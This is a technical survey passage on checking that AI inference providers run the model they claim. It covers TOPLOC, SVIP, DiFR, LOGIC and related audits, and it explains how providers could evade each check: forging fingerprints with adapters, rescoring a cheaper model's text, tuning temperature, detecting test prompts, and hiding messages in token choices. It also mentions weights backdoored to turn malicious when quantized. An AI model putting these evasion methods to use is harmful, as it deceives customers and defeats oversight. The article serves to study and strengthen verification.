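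The comparison works much better for large activations than for small ones. Each activation is a sum of many terms, and the rounding error depends on the size of those terms. A small activation is often the result of large terms cancelling. For example, if rounding turns 8.14 into 8.15, then 8.14 − 8.11 comes out as 0.04 instead of 0.03, which is off by a third. The same error changes 8.14 + 8.11 by less than 0.1%.

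Suppose that noise shifts every activation by 0.02, whatever its size. The exponent changes only if the shift carries the number across a power of two:

| Size of the activation | Chance that the exponent changes |
|---|---|
| 8 to 16 | 0.25% |
| 1 to 2 | 2% |
| 1/8 to 1/4 | 16% |
| 1/32 to 1/16 | 64% |

Real noise is less regular than this, but when Ong and colleagues compared exponents in Llama 3.1 8B, errors were also much rarer among the largest activations. TOPLOC therefore records only those activations.

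### Making the fingerprint

The provider takes its numbers from the last hidden state, the vector that the final layer produces for each token just before the model computes the logits. This vector depends on the prompt and on every layer, so most kinds of cheating change it. For every 32 new tokens, the provider makes one fingerprint in three steps:

1. **Selection.** It puts the 32 vectors end to end and picks the 128 largest numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, each vector has 4,096 entries, so it picks them from 131,072.
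2. **Shortening the positions.** A position between 0 and 131,071 doesn't fit into two bytes, which can hold only 65,536 different values. The provider therefore looks for a modulus m below 65,536 such that the 128 positions leave 128 different remainders when divided by m.
3. **Encoding.** It finds a polynomial P that gives the right activation at each position. If an activation with the 16-bit code v has a position with remainder x, then P(x) = v.

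The search in the second step is usually short. Two positions share a remainder only if they differ by a multiple of m. If the positions were random, a modulus near 65,500 would give all 128 different remainders about 94% of the time. A modulus of 65,536 would be a poor choice because it equals 16 × 4,096. An entry that is large for one token would collide with the same entry 16 tokens later, and in language models the same few entries are often large for many tokens.

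In the third step, 128 points determine a polynomial with 128 coefficients. Written as fractions, the coefficients could be very long, so the provider calculates with whole numbers modulo a prime below 65,536, which keeps each coefficient to two bytes. Every fingerprint in the examples published with Ong and colleagues' software begins with the prime modulus 65,497. This is larger than the code of any ordinary bf16 number, which is at most 65,407.

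The fingerprint consists of the modulus and the coefficients, which take

2 + 128 × 2 = 258 bytes.

The 32 full vectors would take 32 × 4,096 × 2 = 262,144 bytes, or about 262 KB. The fingerprint is about a thousand times smaller, as Ong and colleagues claim. Most of the reduction comes from keeping only one activation in 1,024. A plain list of the 128 positions and values would take about 528 bytes, and the polynomial takes roughly half that.

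A 1,000-token answer needs 32 fingerprints, or about 8 KB, far less than Maverick's provider sends for a single token.

### A case with three values

A small example shows how the polynomial works. Suppose the fingerprint covers only the three largest activations, their values are whole numbers from 0 to 10, and all arithmetic for the polynomial is modulo the prime 11. The provider finds these activations:

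| Position | Value |
|---|---|
| 4 | 7 |
| 9 | 4 |
| 15 | 8 |

The provider first tries the modulus 11. This fails because 4 and 15 both leave the remainder 4. With the modulus 10, the remainders are 4, 9 and 5, which are all different. The polynomial must therefore satisfy P(4) = 7, P(9) = 4 and P(5) = 8, and the only one with three coefficients that does so is

P(x) = 6 + 9x + 4x² (modulo 11).

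For instance, P(4) = 6 + 36 + 64 = 106, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 11. The provider sends the modulus 10 and the coefficients 6, 9 and 4.

The verifier runs the same model on the same text and finds the three largest activations. They are at the same positions, but because of noise the last value is 9 instead of 8. The verifier divides each position by 10, puts the remainder into P, and gets 7, 4 and 8. It compares these with its own values of 7, 4 and 9, and the provider passes with a tolerance of 1.

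If the provider had used another model, the verifier's largest activations would probably be at different positions from the provider's. Say they are at positions 4, 7 and 13, with values 9, 10 and 8. The polynomial gives 7, 1 and 3 at those positions, so all three comparisons fail. At a position the provider didn't record, the polynomial still returns a number, but that number is unrelated to any activation. The verifier can therefore check positions and values together without extracting the provider's list.

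### The comparison

With real fingerprints, the verifier runs the prompt and answer as one prefill, picks the 128 largest activations in each group of 32 tokens, and evaluates the provider's polynomial at their positions. It then applies three thresholds:

- The exponents may differ for at most 38 of the 128 activations.
- Where the exponents agree, the average difference between the mantissas must stay below a limit.
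- The median difference must also stay below a limit.

A few large errors can raise the average, but the median rises only if most of the values have moved. The verifier must allow some exponent mismatches even when it runs the same model, because the 128th and 129th largest activations may be almost equal. If noise swaps them, the verifier evaluates the polynomial at a position the provider left out and gets an essentially random code, whose exponent matches only about once in 256 times.

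In a test described in the software's documentation, Ong and colleagues simulated noise by multiplying every activation by 1.01. All the exponents still matched, and the mantissas differed by one to two steps on average. This is expected, because one percent is 1.28 steps for a number just above a power of two and nearly 2.56 steps for a number just below the next one.

### Results for models, prompts and hardware

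Ong and colleagues tested honest runs with several types of GPU, different attention kernels and different ways of splitting the model across GPUs. They also tested runs that used the wrong model, an altered prompt or a different number format. TOPLOC classified every case correctly.

Honest runs had at most 28 exponent mismatches out of 128. When the provider altered the prompt, every run had at least 67. The threshold of 38 is 10 above the highest honest count and 29 below the lowest count for an altered prompt.

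Even with an altered prompt, up to 61 of the 128 exponents agreed. If the positions had nothing in common, fewer than one would agree on average. So many probably agreed because the same entries of the hidden state are large under both prompts and change little in size. A hidden instruction that barely affects the answer might therefore produce fewer mismatches than the 67 or more seen here. A different model doesn't share this pattern, so it should be easier to detect than a different prompt.

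The precision tests compared bf16 with fp32. A provider that promises fp32 but computes in bf16 fails, because an fp32 verifier can detect errors far smaller than the smallest step of a bf16 mantissa. If the customer ordered bf16 and the provider computes in fp32, the results pass because they round to nearly the same bf16 numbers. This does no harm, since fp32 is more accurate and costs the provider more.

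### SVIP: a trained detector

TOPLOC's verifier must have the weights and a GPU that can run the model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SVIP*, remove this requirement by training small networks to recognize a model from its hidden states. They have in mind a marketplace that connects users with independent providers. The marketplace trains the networks once for each model, and the check then runs between the user and the provider:

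1. The user holds a secret of 48 bits. The provider receives only an encoded version of it.
2. The provider runs the model on the prompt. It feeds the last layer's hidden states and the encoded secret into a small network, which compresses them to 1,024 numbers, and returns these.
3. The user's copy of a second network turns the 1,024 numbers into a prediction of a label, a list of 128 numbers.
4. A third network computes the correct label directly from the prompt and the secret. The provider passes if the prediction is close enough.

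The label is arbitrary. The marketplace trains the networks to predict it correctly from the claimed model's hidden states, and the prediction usually fails with hidden states from any other model.

The secret prevents a simple attack. In a version without it, a provider could compute the correct label and search for 1,024 numbers that produce it, without running a language model. The attack worked 99.9% of the time.

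| | TOPLOC | SVIP |
|---|---|---|
| Data from the provider | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | about 4 KB per prompt |
| What the verifier needs | the full model and a suitable GPU | 1.4 GB of memory for small networks |
| Verifier's work | one prefill of the text | less than 0.01 seconds |
| Preparation | choosing three thresholds | training the networks; retraining takes up to 1.5 hours |
| Honest work rejected | none in the paper's tests | 3.0 to 4.4% of prompts |
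| Wrong model accepted | none in the paper's tests | up to 2.4% of prompts |

Sun and colleagues deliberately set SVIP's tolerance so that about 5% of honest prompts fail. These are false positives, though the paper calls them false negatives. The user judges the provider by its pass rate over many prompts, which makes a complete swap easy to detect. When the claimed model is Llama 3.1 70B and the substitute is Llama 2 7B, an honest provider passes 96.9% of the time and a dishonest one 0.8%. If the user sends 30 prompts and requires half of them to pass, Sun and colleagues estimate the chance of rejecting an honest provider as 1.7 × 10^−49. Their approximation breaks down for such rare events, and the exact formula gives about 10^−16, which is still negligible.

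The error rates matter more when a provider cheats only sometimes. If it swaps the model for a tenth of the prompts, its pass rate falls from 96.9% to about 87%, and the user needs roughly 80 prompts to tell the two rates apart with 95% confidence. With TOPLOC, 29 prompts would be enough if it detected every swap, because a single failure is strong evidence.

SVIP also checks much less of the computation, since it examines only the hidden states of the prompt. Sun and colleagues cut or padded every prompt to 48 tokens in their experiments. A provider could run the claimed model on those tokens, return a correct result for the check, and use a cheaper model to write the answer. This would save nearly as much computation as a complete swap, because a short prompt takes little processing compared with generating a long answer. Sun and colleagues mention including the answer as a possible extension.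 The substitutes in their main tests were also separate models with at most 7 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether SVIP can detect a quantized copy of the claimed model.

The marketplace also has to change the secret after 400 to 600 prompts, because a provider can collect examples of correct results and train an adapter, a small network that makes a cheaper model's hidden states look like those of the claimed model. A provider can also pose as a user, collect secrets with their encoded versions, and learn to decode them, so Sun and colleagues would retrain everything after 200,000 secrets, or 80 to 120 million prompts.

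These limits are generous to the attacker, because Sun and colleagues count the system as secure while an attack succeeds less than half the time. With 200,000 examples, an attacker could already decode 12 to 40% of new secrets, depending on the model, though with 10,000 it decoded none. To keep attackers to 10,000 examples, a marketplace would have to retrain after 4 to 6 million prompts, which seems practical because retraining takes an hour and a half.

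### How far the 100% goes

TOPLOC's perfect score depends on which kinds of cheating the tests included. The results for honest runs and altered prompts were so far apart that any threshold in the gap separates them without error. Ong and colleagues acknowledge several subtler changes that might fall below the threshold.

**8-bit floating point.** Ong and colleagues expect only a small margin between fp8 and bf16, and a rough estimate supports this. If fp8 weights change a matrix product by about 2.5%, an activation that changes by the same proportion moves three to six mantissa steps and usually keeps its exponent. TOPLOC selects activations that noise hardly affects, and quantization hardly affects them either. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) nevertheless write in *INTELLECT-2* that TOPLOC reliably detects quantized models. Karvonen and colleagues disagree and blame the use of one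 threshold for all models. The fp32 result can't settle this, because replacing fp32 with bf16 is a different and much less tempting shortcut than replacing bf16 with 8 bits.

Ong and colleagues list compressing the KV cache as a way to cheat, but they didn't test it. Compression leaves the weights unchanged, so it may affect the last hidden state even less than fp8 weights do.

A provider could fine-tune the model slightly, for instance to make it recommend a product, and serve the result under the original name. If the training changes the weights only slightly, the largest activations will stay in the same places with nearly the same values. The customer might care more about this change than about quantization, because someone chose how it would affect the answers.

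A customer who gets a refund after a failed check has a reason to look for prompts that make the activations unusually unstable, so that the provider fails despite running the right model. The tests used ordinary prompts, and a customer searching for unstable ones might cause more than the 28 mismatches in the worst honest result. The risk is greatest in an open market and disappears where the customer can't choose the prompts.

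The most serious gap is that a provider can have a smaller, cheaper model write the answer, then run the finished text through the claimed model once and make the fingerprints from that pass. The check passes because the activations are genuine. Karvonen and colleagues describe such fingerprints as evidence that the claimed model can reproduce the activations for a text, but not that it wrote the text.

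Suppose a provider has an 8-billion-parameter model write the text in place of a 70-billion-parameter one. Writing takes about 11% of the compute time of honest generation. If prefill is three to five times as fast as decode, running the larger model over the finished text adds 20 to 33%, so the provider saves more than half of the compute time. The verifier also relies on prefill being faster than decode, so speeding up prefill makes both verification and this kind of cheating faster.

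A provider might also try to avoid the extra pass by forging the fingerprints. It knows which activations the verifier will compare, because TOPLOC has no secret and no random challenge. As with SVIP, it could train an adapter to predict the large model's hidden states from the small model's. But it would have to get at least 90 of 128 positions and exponents right in every group of 32 tokens, which is probably much harder than staying within SVIP's tolerance. For most providers, running the large model once over the finished text would be simpler.

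### INTELLECT-2 and the added checks

To address the cheaper-model problem, Prime Intellect also checked the choice of tokens. It first did so in the 2025 training run for INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The run used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct solutions. Anyone could generate attempts on their own GPUs. The company updated the weights on trusted machines, using only attempts that had passed its checks.

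This setting suits TOPLOC well because the company already has the weights and GPUs that a verifier needs, and because most of the computation was in the part it had to delegate. Jaghouar and colleagues report that generating the attempts took about 4.5 times as much computation as the training.

The contributors' software built the fingerprints on the CPU while the GPU continued with the next tokens, so generation slowed by only about 1%. Trusted validators then checked a random sample of the submitted files, usually within a minute. A contributor whose file failed lost its reward or deposit, which is known as slashing, and had to leave the pool. Sampling saves the validators work, but it deters cheating only if the penalty is large enough. If they check one file in ten, the penalty must be more than nine times what a contributor gains from one dishonest file.

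Two of the additional checks concern the text itself:

- **Token probabilities.** The validator looks up the probability that the claimed model gave to each token in the text. In honest attempts, most of these are close to 1. If a smaller model wrote the text, there is a second cluster near 0, made up of tokens that the large model would almost never have chosen.
- **The ending.** Long attempts cost more, so a contributor may want to stop early. An attempt must either reach the maximum length or end with the model's end-of-text token, and the model must have given that token a probability above 0.1.

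The probability check should catch text from a much weaker model. A quantized copy of the same model would mostly choose tokens that are also likely under the original, so the second cluster might be too small to notice. The rule about endings can also reject honest work, because an ending token with a probability of 5% should still be sampled one time in twenty. This is probably rare, since a model usually gives the ending token a probability close to 1 once the solution is complete.

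Contributors couldn't choose their own problems. The software calculated which problems each contributor got from the contributor's address, the training step and the number of files already submitted, and the validator repeated the calculation. Jaghouar and colleagues introduced this rule to keep contributors from picking easy problems, but it also rules out prompts designed to cause false alarms.

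Slight fine-tuning is a practical concern in such a run because the weights change slightly at every step. Each new version was a 62 GB download that took 14 minutes on average, so a contributor could save time by continuing with the previous version and claiming to have used the new one. TOPLOC would probably not detect this, because two successive versions differ by only eight small updates. The damage would be limited, though. In a smaller experiment, training went just as well when the attempts were generated with weights up to four steps old.

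A damaged download could make honest contributors fail the check, so their software compared a cryptographic hash of the downloaded weights with one published by the company. An exact hash works here because the weights are a fixed file, and an intact copy has exactly the same bits as the original.

### TOPLOC v2 and what followed

In June 2025, Prime Intellect started a larger project to generate training data with volunteers' GPUs. Its launch announcement, *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025), acknowledges that the original TOPLOC couldn't detect when a provider changed how it picked tokens, including by submitting text that the model never generated. TOPLOC v2 makes the random numbers used for sampling reproducible, so a verifier can work out which token the provider should have picked.

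TOPLOC v2 also handles models split among contributors who don't know each other. DeepSeek-R1, the largest model in the project, has hundreds of billions of parameters, too many for one consumer GPU, so each contributor held a few consecutive layers and passed its activations to the next contributor. The verifier first checks only the output of the final layers. If it is correct, everyone in the group gets paid, because a mistake in earlier layers would have changed it. If the check fails, the verifier reruns each contributor's layers in turn until it finds the first wrong result, and only that contributor loses its reward.

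The project produced four million reasoning traces in three days on 1,253 GPUs, from consumer cards to data-centre machines. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports that checking a result typically took one twenty-fifth of the computation that generated it. This saving is much larger than the three- to fivefold saving that Karvonen and colleagues give for prefill, perhaps because contributors' GPUs spent much of their time waiting for data from one another. It is well below the hundredfold speedup that Jaghouar and colleagues mention as the maximum. At this ratio, a company could check every answer with 4% more computation.

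Prime Intellect penalized contributors 37 times and counts all 37 cases as false positives, which gives a rate of 0.000925%, or about one in 108,000 traces. If the company checked only a sample, as it did for INTELLECT-2, the rate among the traces it checked was higher. The rate is still impressively low for such a varied collection of machines, and it is far better evidence of TOPLOC's tolerance for noise than the tests in the original paper, but it is no evidence that TOPLOC catches cheating. If all 37 penalties were mistakes, the checks caught no dishonest contributors, either because nobody cheated or because the cheating went unnoticed. To measure the detection rate, the company would have had to submit some wrong results on purpose.

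In July 2025, Prime Intellect planned to use the new data in its next distributed training run, as a step towards a model called INTELLECT-3. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained that model on up to 512 data-centre GPUs. TOPLOC isn't among the infrastructure components the paper lists. The company presumably controlled these machines itself, so it would have had no untrusted contributors to check.

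## DiFR: random projections and shared random seeds

TOPLOC may miss quantization, and it can't show whether the claimed model wrote a text or only processed it afterwards. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues published a method for each problem. Activation-DiFR uses a fingerprint that reacts more strongly to small changes in the activations. In Token-DiFR, the provider and the verifier sample with the same random numbers, so the verifier can work out which token should have come next at every position without needing a fingerprint. DiFR stands for "divergence from reference", because both methods measure how much a provider's results differ from those of a trusted copy of the model.

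### Random projections

In Activation-DiFR, both parties use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix P. Its k rows are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. For each recorded token, the provider multiplies the activation vector a by P and sends the k resulting numbers. The verifier replays the text, obtains its own activations â, and calculates the distance

d = ‖Pa − Pâ‖,

which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. With k = 8, a vector of 4,096 activations shrinks to eight numbers.

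The distance d between the short vectors, once rescaled, gives a good estimate of the distance between the long ones. Let e = a − â be the full difference, and suppose it has only two entries, 3 and 4, so its squared length is 3² + 4² = 25. Along any other pair of perpendicular directions, the squares of its components also add up to 25, so the squared component along a random direction averages 12.5, half the total. In D dimensions, k random perpendicular directions capture k/D of the squared length on average. The verifier can therefore estimate the full distance by multiplying d by √(D/k).

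The typical error of this estimate is about 1/√(2k), which is 25% for k = 8 and 12.5% for k = 32. The error hardly depends on D, so longer activation vectors don't need longer fingerprints. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984) extends this result to many vectors. A random projection preserves all distances among N vectors to within a fraction ε if k is at least a small multiple of ln N/ε². An error of 25% is acceptable here because the verifier only has to distinguish the small distances caused by noise from the larger ones caused by quantization.

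Each projected number is a random combination of all the activations, like the sums in Freivalds' check. Quantization shifts nearly all the activations a little, and a projection reflects the combined effect, whereas TOPLOC checks only the few activations that change least.

The provider knows P, so it could try to forge the k numbers. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a provider with a degraded model would also have to run the correct one to produce valid fingerprints. This is probably true of simple cheating, but attackers of SVIP trained small networks to imitate another model's hidden states, and a similar attack might work here. Changing P for every request would make such an attack harder, since the attacker could no longer train for k fixed combinations.

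### Sampling with a shared seed

Token-DiFR relies on the way most inference engines, including vLLM, pick a token at random. The engine draws a number u between 0 and 1 for each token i in the vocabulary and converts it to g_i = −ln(−ln u), which follows a distribution called the Gumbel distribution. It then picks the token with the highest value of

ℓ_i + T·g_i,

where ℓ_i is the token's logit and T is the temperature. This is the Gumbel-max rule.

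The rule picks each token with the softmax probability that the engine is supposed to use. The number −ln u behaves like a random waiting time, and picking the highest sum is equivalent to picking the token that finishes first in a race. Token i finishes at a rate of e^(ℓ_i/T), so its chance of finishing first is that rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax formula.

A computer generates its random numbers from a seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. If the verifier knows the seed, it can add the same noise to its own logits and find the token t̂ that it would have picked. The provider's token t* then gets the score

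δ = (ℓ_t̂ + T·g_t̂) − (ℓ_t* + T·g_t*),

with all four terms taken from the verifier's computation. The score is zero if the tokens are the same. Otherwise it shows by how much the provider's token lost.

Suppose a text begins "The sky is", the temperature is 1, and the vocabulary has three tokens:

| Token | Verifier's logit | Probability | Noise from the seed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 2.0 | 55% | −0.19 | 1.81 |
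| clear | 1.5 | 33% | 0.67 | 2.17 |
| grey | 0.5 | 12% | 1.50 | 2.00 |

With this seed, the right token is "clear", although "blue" is more likely in general. If the provider returns "clear", the score is 0. If it runs a quantized model whose logits are 2.1, 1.3 and 0.6, its sums are 1.91, 1.97 and 2.10, so it returns "grey" and gets a score of 2.17 − 2.00 = 0.17. If it ignores the seed and returns "blue", the score is 0.36, whereas a test based only on probabilities would not flag "blue".

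A single mismatch proves little, because rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen even when the provider is honest. The verifier therefore averages the scores of many tokens. Engines usually discard unlikely tokens before adding the noise. If the verifier would have discarded the provider's token, that token's score is infinite, so the verifier caps all scores.

### Processing a text and writing it

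Activation-DiFR shares TOPLOC's most serious gap, which is that a provider can record genuine activations for text that another model wrote. Karvonen and colleagues call such fingerprints evidence of "reconstructability", which they distinguish from "generation authenticity".

A shared seed closes most of this gap. Suppose a provider has a small model write the answer with the agreed noise and then runs the claimed model over it. At each position, the claimed model's logits and the noise determine the right token. The text is exactly what the claimed model would have written up to the first mismatch. The provider has to replace that token with the right one and regenerate the rest, because every later token depends on it. If it repeats this until no mismatches remain, the customer receives the text they paid for. Song likewise treats this procedure as legitimate if every token in the final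 text follows the sampling rule. If the provider skips the corrections, the verifier can count the remaining mismatches.

When two tokens have nearly equal sums, the verifier has to accept either one. A provider can therefore still choose between them, and it could use these choices to hide a message in the text. Cankaya points out that statistical checks limit how much information can leak this way but can't reduce it to zero.

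A provider could also change a few important words. In a batch of 10,000 tokens, one replaced token with a score of 5 raises the average by 0.0005. The average for honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B typically varies by about 0.0004, so the change would go unnoticed. A verifier that also checks for individual very high scores is more likely to catch it, since scores in honest runs of that model exceed 4.3 for only about one token in 100,000.

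### What the provider has to disclose

The software package *token-difr* requires the verifier to enter the same temperature, seed and two settings for discarding unlikely tokens that the provider used. The provider also has to accept a seed with each request, which vLLM already allows, and disclose its sampling rule. HuggingFace's library, for example, draws a single random number and picks the token whose share of the total probability contains it. A verifier needs a different score for that rule. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that providers of open models agree on one standard sampler, which would add little overhead because sampling takes a small part of the computing time.

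In return, the provider does no extra work and sends no extra data. Anyone who has kept the prompt, answer, settings and seed can check the request later, which Karvonen and colleagues emphasize as the new capability in the ICML 2026 version. Systematic faults affect all answers, so a customer needs to replay only a small sample. At a few dollars per million tokens, replaying 10,000 tokens costs a few cents.

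The verifier needs the weights and the complete prompt. Song notes that customers of closed models have neither, since providers often add hidden instructions to the prompt. A company that keeps its model secret can still check its own servers. Token-DiFR would probably have detected Anthropic's compiler fault, because removing the most likely token often changes which token is sampled.

### Three models, nine configurations

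Karvonen and colleagues tested both methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each model answered 2,000 prompts with up to 512 tokens. The reference configuration ran in bf16 at temperature 1 on an H200 GPU with vLLM. Four honest variants used an A100, split the model across four GPUs of either type, or replaced vLLM with HuggingFace's library. Four faulty configurations used 4-bit weights, an fp8 KV cache, a temperature of 1.1 or the wrong seed. They report a total of about a million tokens per configuration, but their score tables count between 380,000 and 810,000.

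The verifier replayed every text with the reference configuration. Karvonen and colleagues then averaged the scores over random batches of 1 to 10,000 tokens, set the threshold on half the data, and tested it on the other half.

Their headline result for 4-bit weights is an AUC above 0.999, which Token-DiFR reaches with 300 tokens and Activation-DiFR with two. This value covers all possible thresholds, including those that reject many honest batches. The table is stricter and counts only thresholds that reject at most 1% of them. It shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the most difficult of the three models:

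| Fault | Token-DiFR, 300 tokens | Token-DiFR, 3,000 tokens | Token-DiFR, 10,000 tokens | Activation-DiFR, 2 tokens | Activation-DiFR, 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| fp8 KV cache | 0.587 | 0.930 | 1.000 | 0.571 | 0.998 |
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.507 | 0.506 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.508 | 0.507 |

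Token-DiFR needs hundreds of tokens because even a quantized model usually picks the expected token. For the two 8-billion-parameter models, about 1% of tokens differed in honest runs and 7 to 8% with 4-bit weights. In 300 tokens, that is about three mismatches from an honest provider and more than 20 from one secretly using 4-bit weights. Even with the wrong seed, 76 to 85% of tokens matched, because a language model often assigns nearly all the probability to one token.

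An activation fingerprint provides evidence at every position, even where both sides pick the same token. But the seed and temperature don't affect the activations for a given text, so Activation-DiFR can't detect errors in them. It still reached an AUC of about 0.85 for the wrong seed, probably because the faulty runs all used one hardware setup while the honest runs used several, and the activations differed with the hardware. Restricting the AUC to false-positive rates of at most 1% removes nearly all of this effect.

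Karvonen and colleagues also simulated a software bug that, for 1% of tokens, picks uniformly at random from the 2 or 32 most likely options. For Llama 3.1 8B, Token-DiFR detected both versions with fairly small batches. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score wasn't enough to detect the milder version, but a variant that sets all but the highest 0.01% of scores to zero perfectly separated buggy from correct outputs with 10,000 tokens. Calculating several scores takes almost no extra compute once the verifier has replayed the text, so the researchers suggest using more than one.

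### Fewer bytes than TOPLOC

The next table compares the bytes per token each fingerprint needs to detect an fp8 KV cache, again with at most 1% false positives. Each cell lists Activation-DiFR first and TOPLOC second.

| AUC to reach | Llama 3.1 8B, both on H200 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, both on H200 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, provider on A100 and verifier on H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.125 / 0.219 | 0.156 / 0.312 | 1.438 / 7.25 |
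| 0.99 | 0.219 / 0.406 | 0.219 / 0.438 | 2 / 14.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.312 / 0.625 | 0.281 / 0.562 | 7.25 / 32 |
| 0.9999 | 0.375 / 0.75 | 0.375 / 0.75 | 30 / 54 |

If both sides use the same GPU, Activation-DiFR needs about half as much data as TOPLOC. The average can be below one byte per token because the provider records only some of the tokens. For instance, 0.375 bytes per token means 12 numbers for every 32 tokens.

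Using different GPUs makes the task much harder for both methods and increases Activation-DiFR's advantage. To reach an AUC of 0.999 for a 1,000-token answer, the provider must send about 7 KB with Activation-DiFR and 32 KB with TOPLOC. The table counts one byte per recorded number. TOPLOC's actual format uses two, so the real sizes may be twice as large, but the ratio between the methods stays the same if Activation-DiFR also uses two.

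The results also show that TOPLOC's choice of large activations doesn't prevent it from detecting quantization. This comparison fitted a threshold to each model, instead of using Ong and colleagues' fixed thresholds for all models, and could detect an fp8 KV cache from TOPLOC's values. A company that already runs TOPLOC could probably catch more cheating just by calibrating it for each model.

### Which differences count as noise

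To set a threshold, the verifier needs examples of honest work. Karvonen and colleagues pooled the scores from several honest configurations, so that a provider wouldn't fail just because it used a different GPU. This made little difference for the two smaller models. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, some honest configurations deviated more from the reference than some faulty ones:

| Configuration of Qwen3-30B-A3B | Tokens that match | Average score |
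|---|---|---|
| Honest, same set-up as the verifier | 99.9% | 0.00 |
| Honest, one A100 | 97% | 0.02 |
| Honest, HuggingFace library | 95% | 0.06 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 99% | 0.00 |
| fp8 weights | 97% | 0.01 |
| fp8 KV cache | 96% | 0.02 |
| 4-bit weights | 93% | 0.05 |

These are raw, uncapped averages that exclude tokens the verifier would have discarded. A threshold loose enough to accept honest runs on the A100 also accepts runs at a temperature of 1.1, which explains the failures in the results above. When the verifier compared only runs on its own set-up, it could detect even this small change in temperature with a few thousand tokens.

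The HuggingFace version has a higher average score than the 4-bit model. Token-DiFR can still distinguish them, probably for two reasons. Much of HuggingFace's average comes from a few very high scores, which the cap reduces, and the 4-bit model more often picks tokens that the verifier would have discarded (1.1% of the time against 0.2%). But with HuggingFace in the pool, an fp8 KV cache became difficult to detect. Karvonen and colleagues therefore left HuggingFace out of the main pool for this model and reported its results separately. They don't know whether the differences come from the mixture-of-experts design or from the software.

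This decision affects what the verifier can conclude from the test. A provider that uses HuggingFace's library, a standard way to run the model, commits no fraud but might still fail under the main threshold. If the verifier adds the library to the pool, however, other providers can quantize their KV caches with little risk of failing. Karvonen and colleagues leave the choice to the user. Providers shouldn't make it, because each noisy implementation added to the pool gives them more room to save money.

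Karvonen and colleagues also propose a simpler rule. The verifier makes a small deliberate change to a single reference implementation, such as using an fp8 KV cache or a temperature of 1.1, and accepts any provider that deviates no more than the changed version does. A contract could state this limit in one sentence. The limit would also let every provider make that change, so the customer should pick one they would accept.

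Alternatively, the verifier can match the provider's set-up. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that fixes the hardware and software and records the seed. In 10,000 runs on two H100 machines, the logits and tokens agreed exactly. But an A100 and an H100 differed by about one part in ten million, so the service needs separate verifiers for each type of GPU. Cankaya found that a major update of NVIDIA's libraries changed a model's hidden states by 1 to 5%, so an honest provider could fail a strict test after a routine upgrade.

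*Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* tests Token-DiFR against an attack in which someone publishes weights that behave normally at full precision but turn malicious once a user quantizes them to 4 bits. With a full-precision reference, Token-DiFR flagged the malicious models, but it also flagged clean models that a provider had openly quantized. With a 4-bit reference, it flagged every malicious model and no clean one. The tests covered three small models and two 4-bit formats. A customer who has agreed to 4-bit weights should therefore compare the provider's answers with those of a 4-bit copy.

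### Tests that need no seed

If a provider won't share its seed, the verifier can still measure the probability the claimed model assigns to each token. The usual measure is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the text. Cross-entropy needs roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens as Token-DiFR to detect quantization. It works better for a small change in temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common and so directly raises the average.

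A provider can manipulate this average by changing the sampling temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit weights raised the cross-entropy from about 0.50 to 0.56, because the quantized model more often picks tokens to which the original assigns low probability. Karvonen and colleagues then lowered the quantized model's temperature to 0.89, which makes it pick likely tokens more often. The cross-entropy fell to 0.46, and the test no longer detected the quantization. The test rejected only high values, so one that also rejected low values might have caught this attempt. The attacker could evade that test too by choosing a temperature closer to 1. For Qwen3-8B, the same temperature of 0.89 brought the cross-entropy to 0.37, compared with 0.38 for an honest provider. Token-DiFR's average score rose slightly under the attack, from 0.04 to 0.05 for Llama, because the changed temperature creates additional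 mismatches.

*LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) describes a related check that the company inference.net developed for its network of independently owned GPUs. The provider sends the logarithms of the 20 highest token probabilities at each position, which take 25 to 31 bytes per token after compression. The verifier recomputes them at ten random positions and compares the two sets with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A provider passes if the test's p-value is at least 0.95. Two independent samples from the same distribution would fail 95% of the time, but an honest provider and the verifier compute nearly identical numbers. In trials with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, honest providers had p-values above 0.999, while an fp8 version had 0.15 and a 1-billion-parameter model 0.006. Singh considers LOGIC resistant to providers that process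 the prompt with the right model and write the answer with a cheaper one. This holds if the provider sends the cheaper model's probabilities, but it can instead run the claimed model over the finished answer and send those probabilities. Karvonen and colleagues therefore count LOGIC among the fingerprints that can't show which model wrote a text.

### Providers that recognize a test

At temperature 0, the noise drops out of the Gumbel-max rule, so a verifier can use Token-DiFR without a seed or any help from the provider. Karvonen and colleagues used this in November 2025 to audit five public services running Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq scored between the researchers' own bf16 model and the same model with an fp8 KV cache, and SiliconFlow scored close to the fp8 version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra deviated more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used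 an older prompt format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their deviation. A high score therefore shows that a service differs from the reference, but not why.

Such an audit works well against honest mistakes, but a dishonest provider could evade it by running the right model for requests at temperature 0 and a cheaper one for the rest. This would still save money because most customers use higher temperatures. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which identifies models from one-token answers, lists a similar cheat, in which the provider recognizes published test prompts and sends only those to the genuine model.

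Specially designed test prompts may make this easier. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (2026) examines five methods that look for inputs whose outputs change as soon as someone alters the model. That sensitivity also helps a provider recognize the inputs. When the provider filtered for them, all five methods lost their advantage over ordinary inputs. Attempts to disguise the inputs made them less sensitive or harder to generate.

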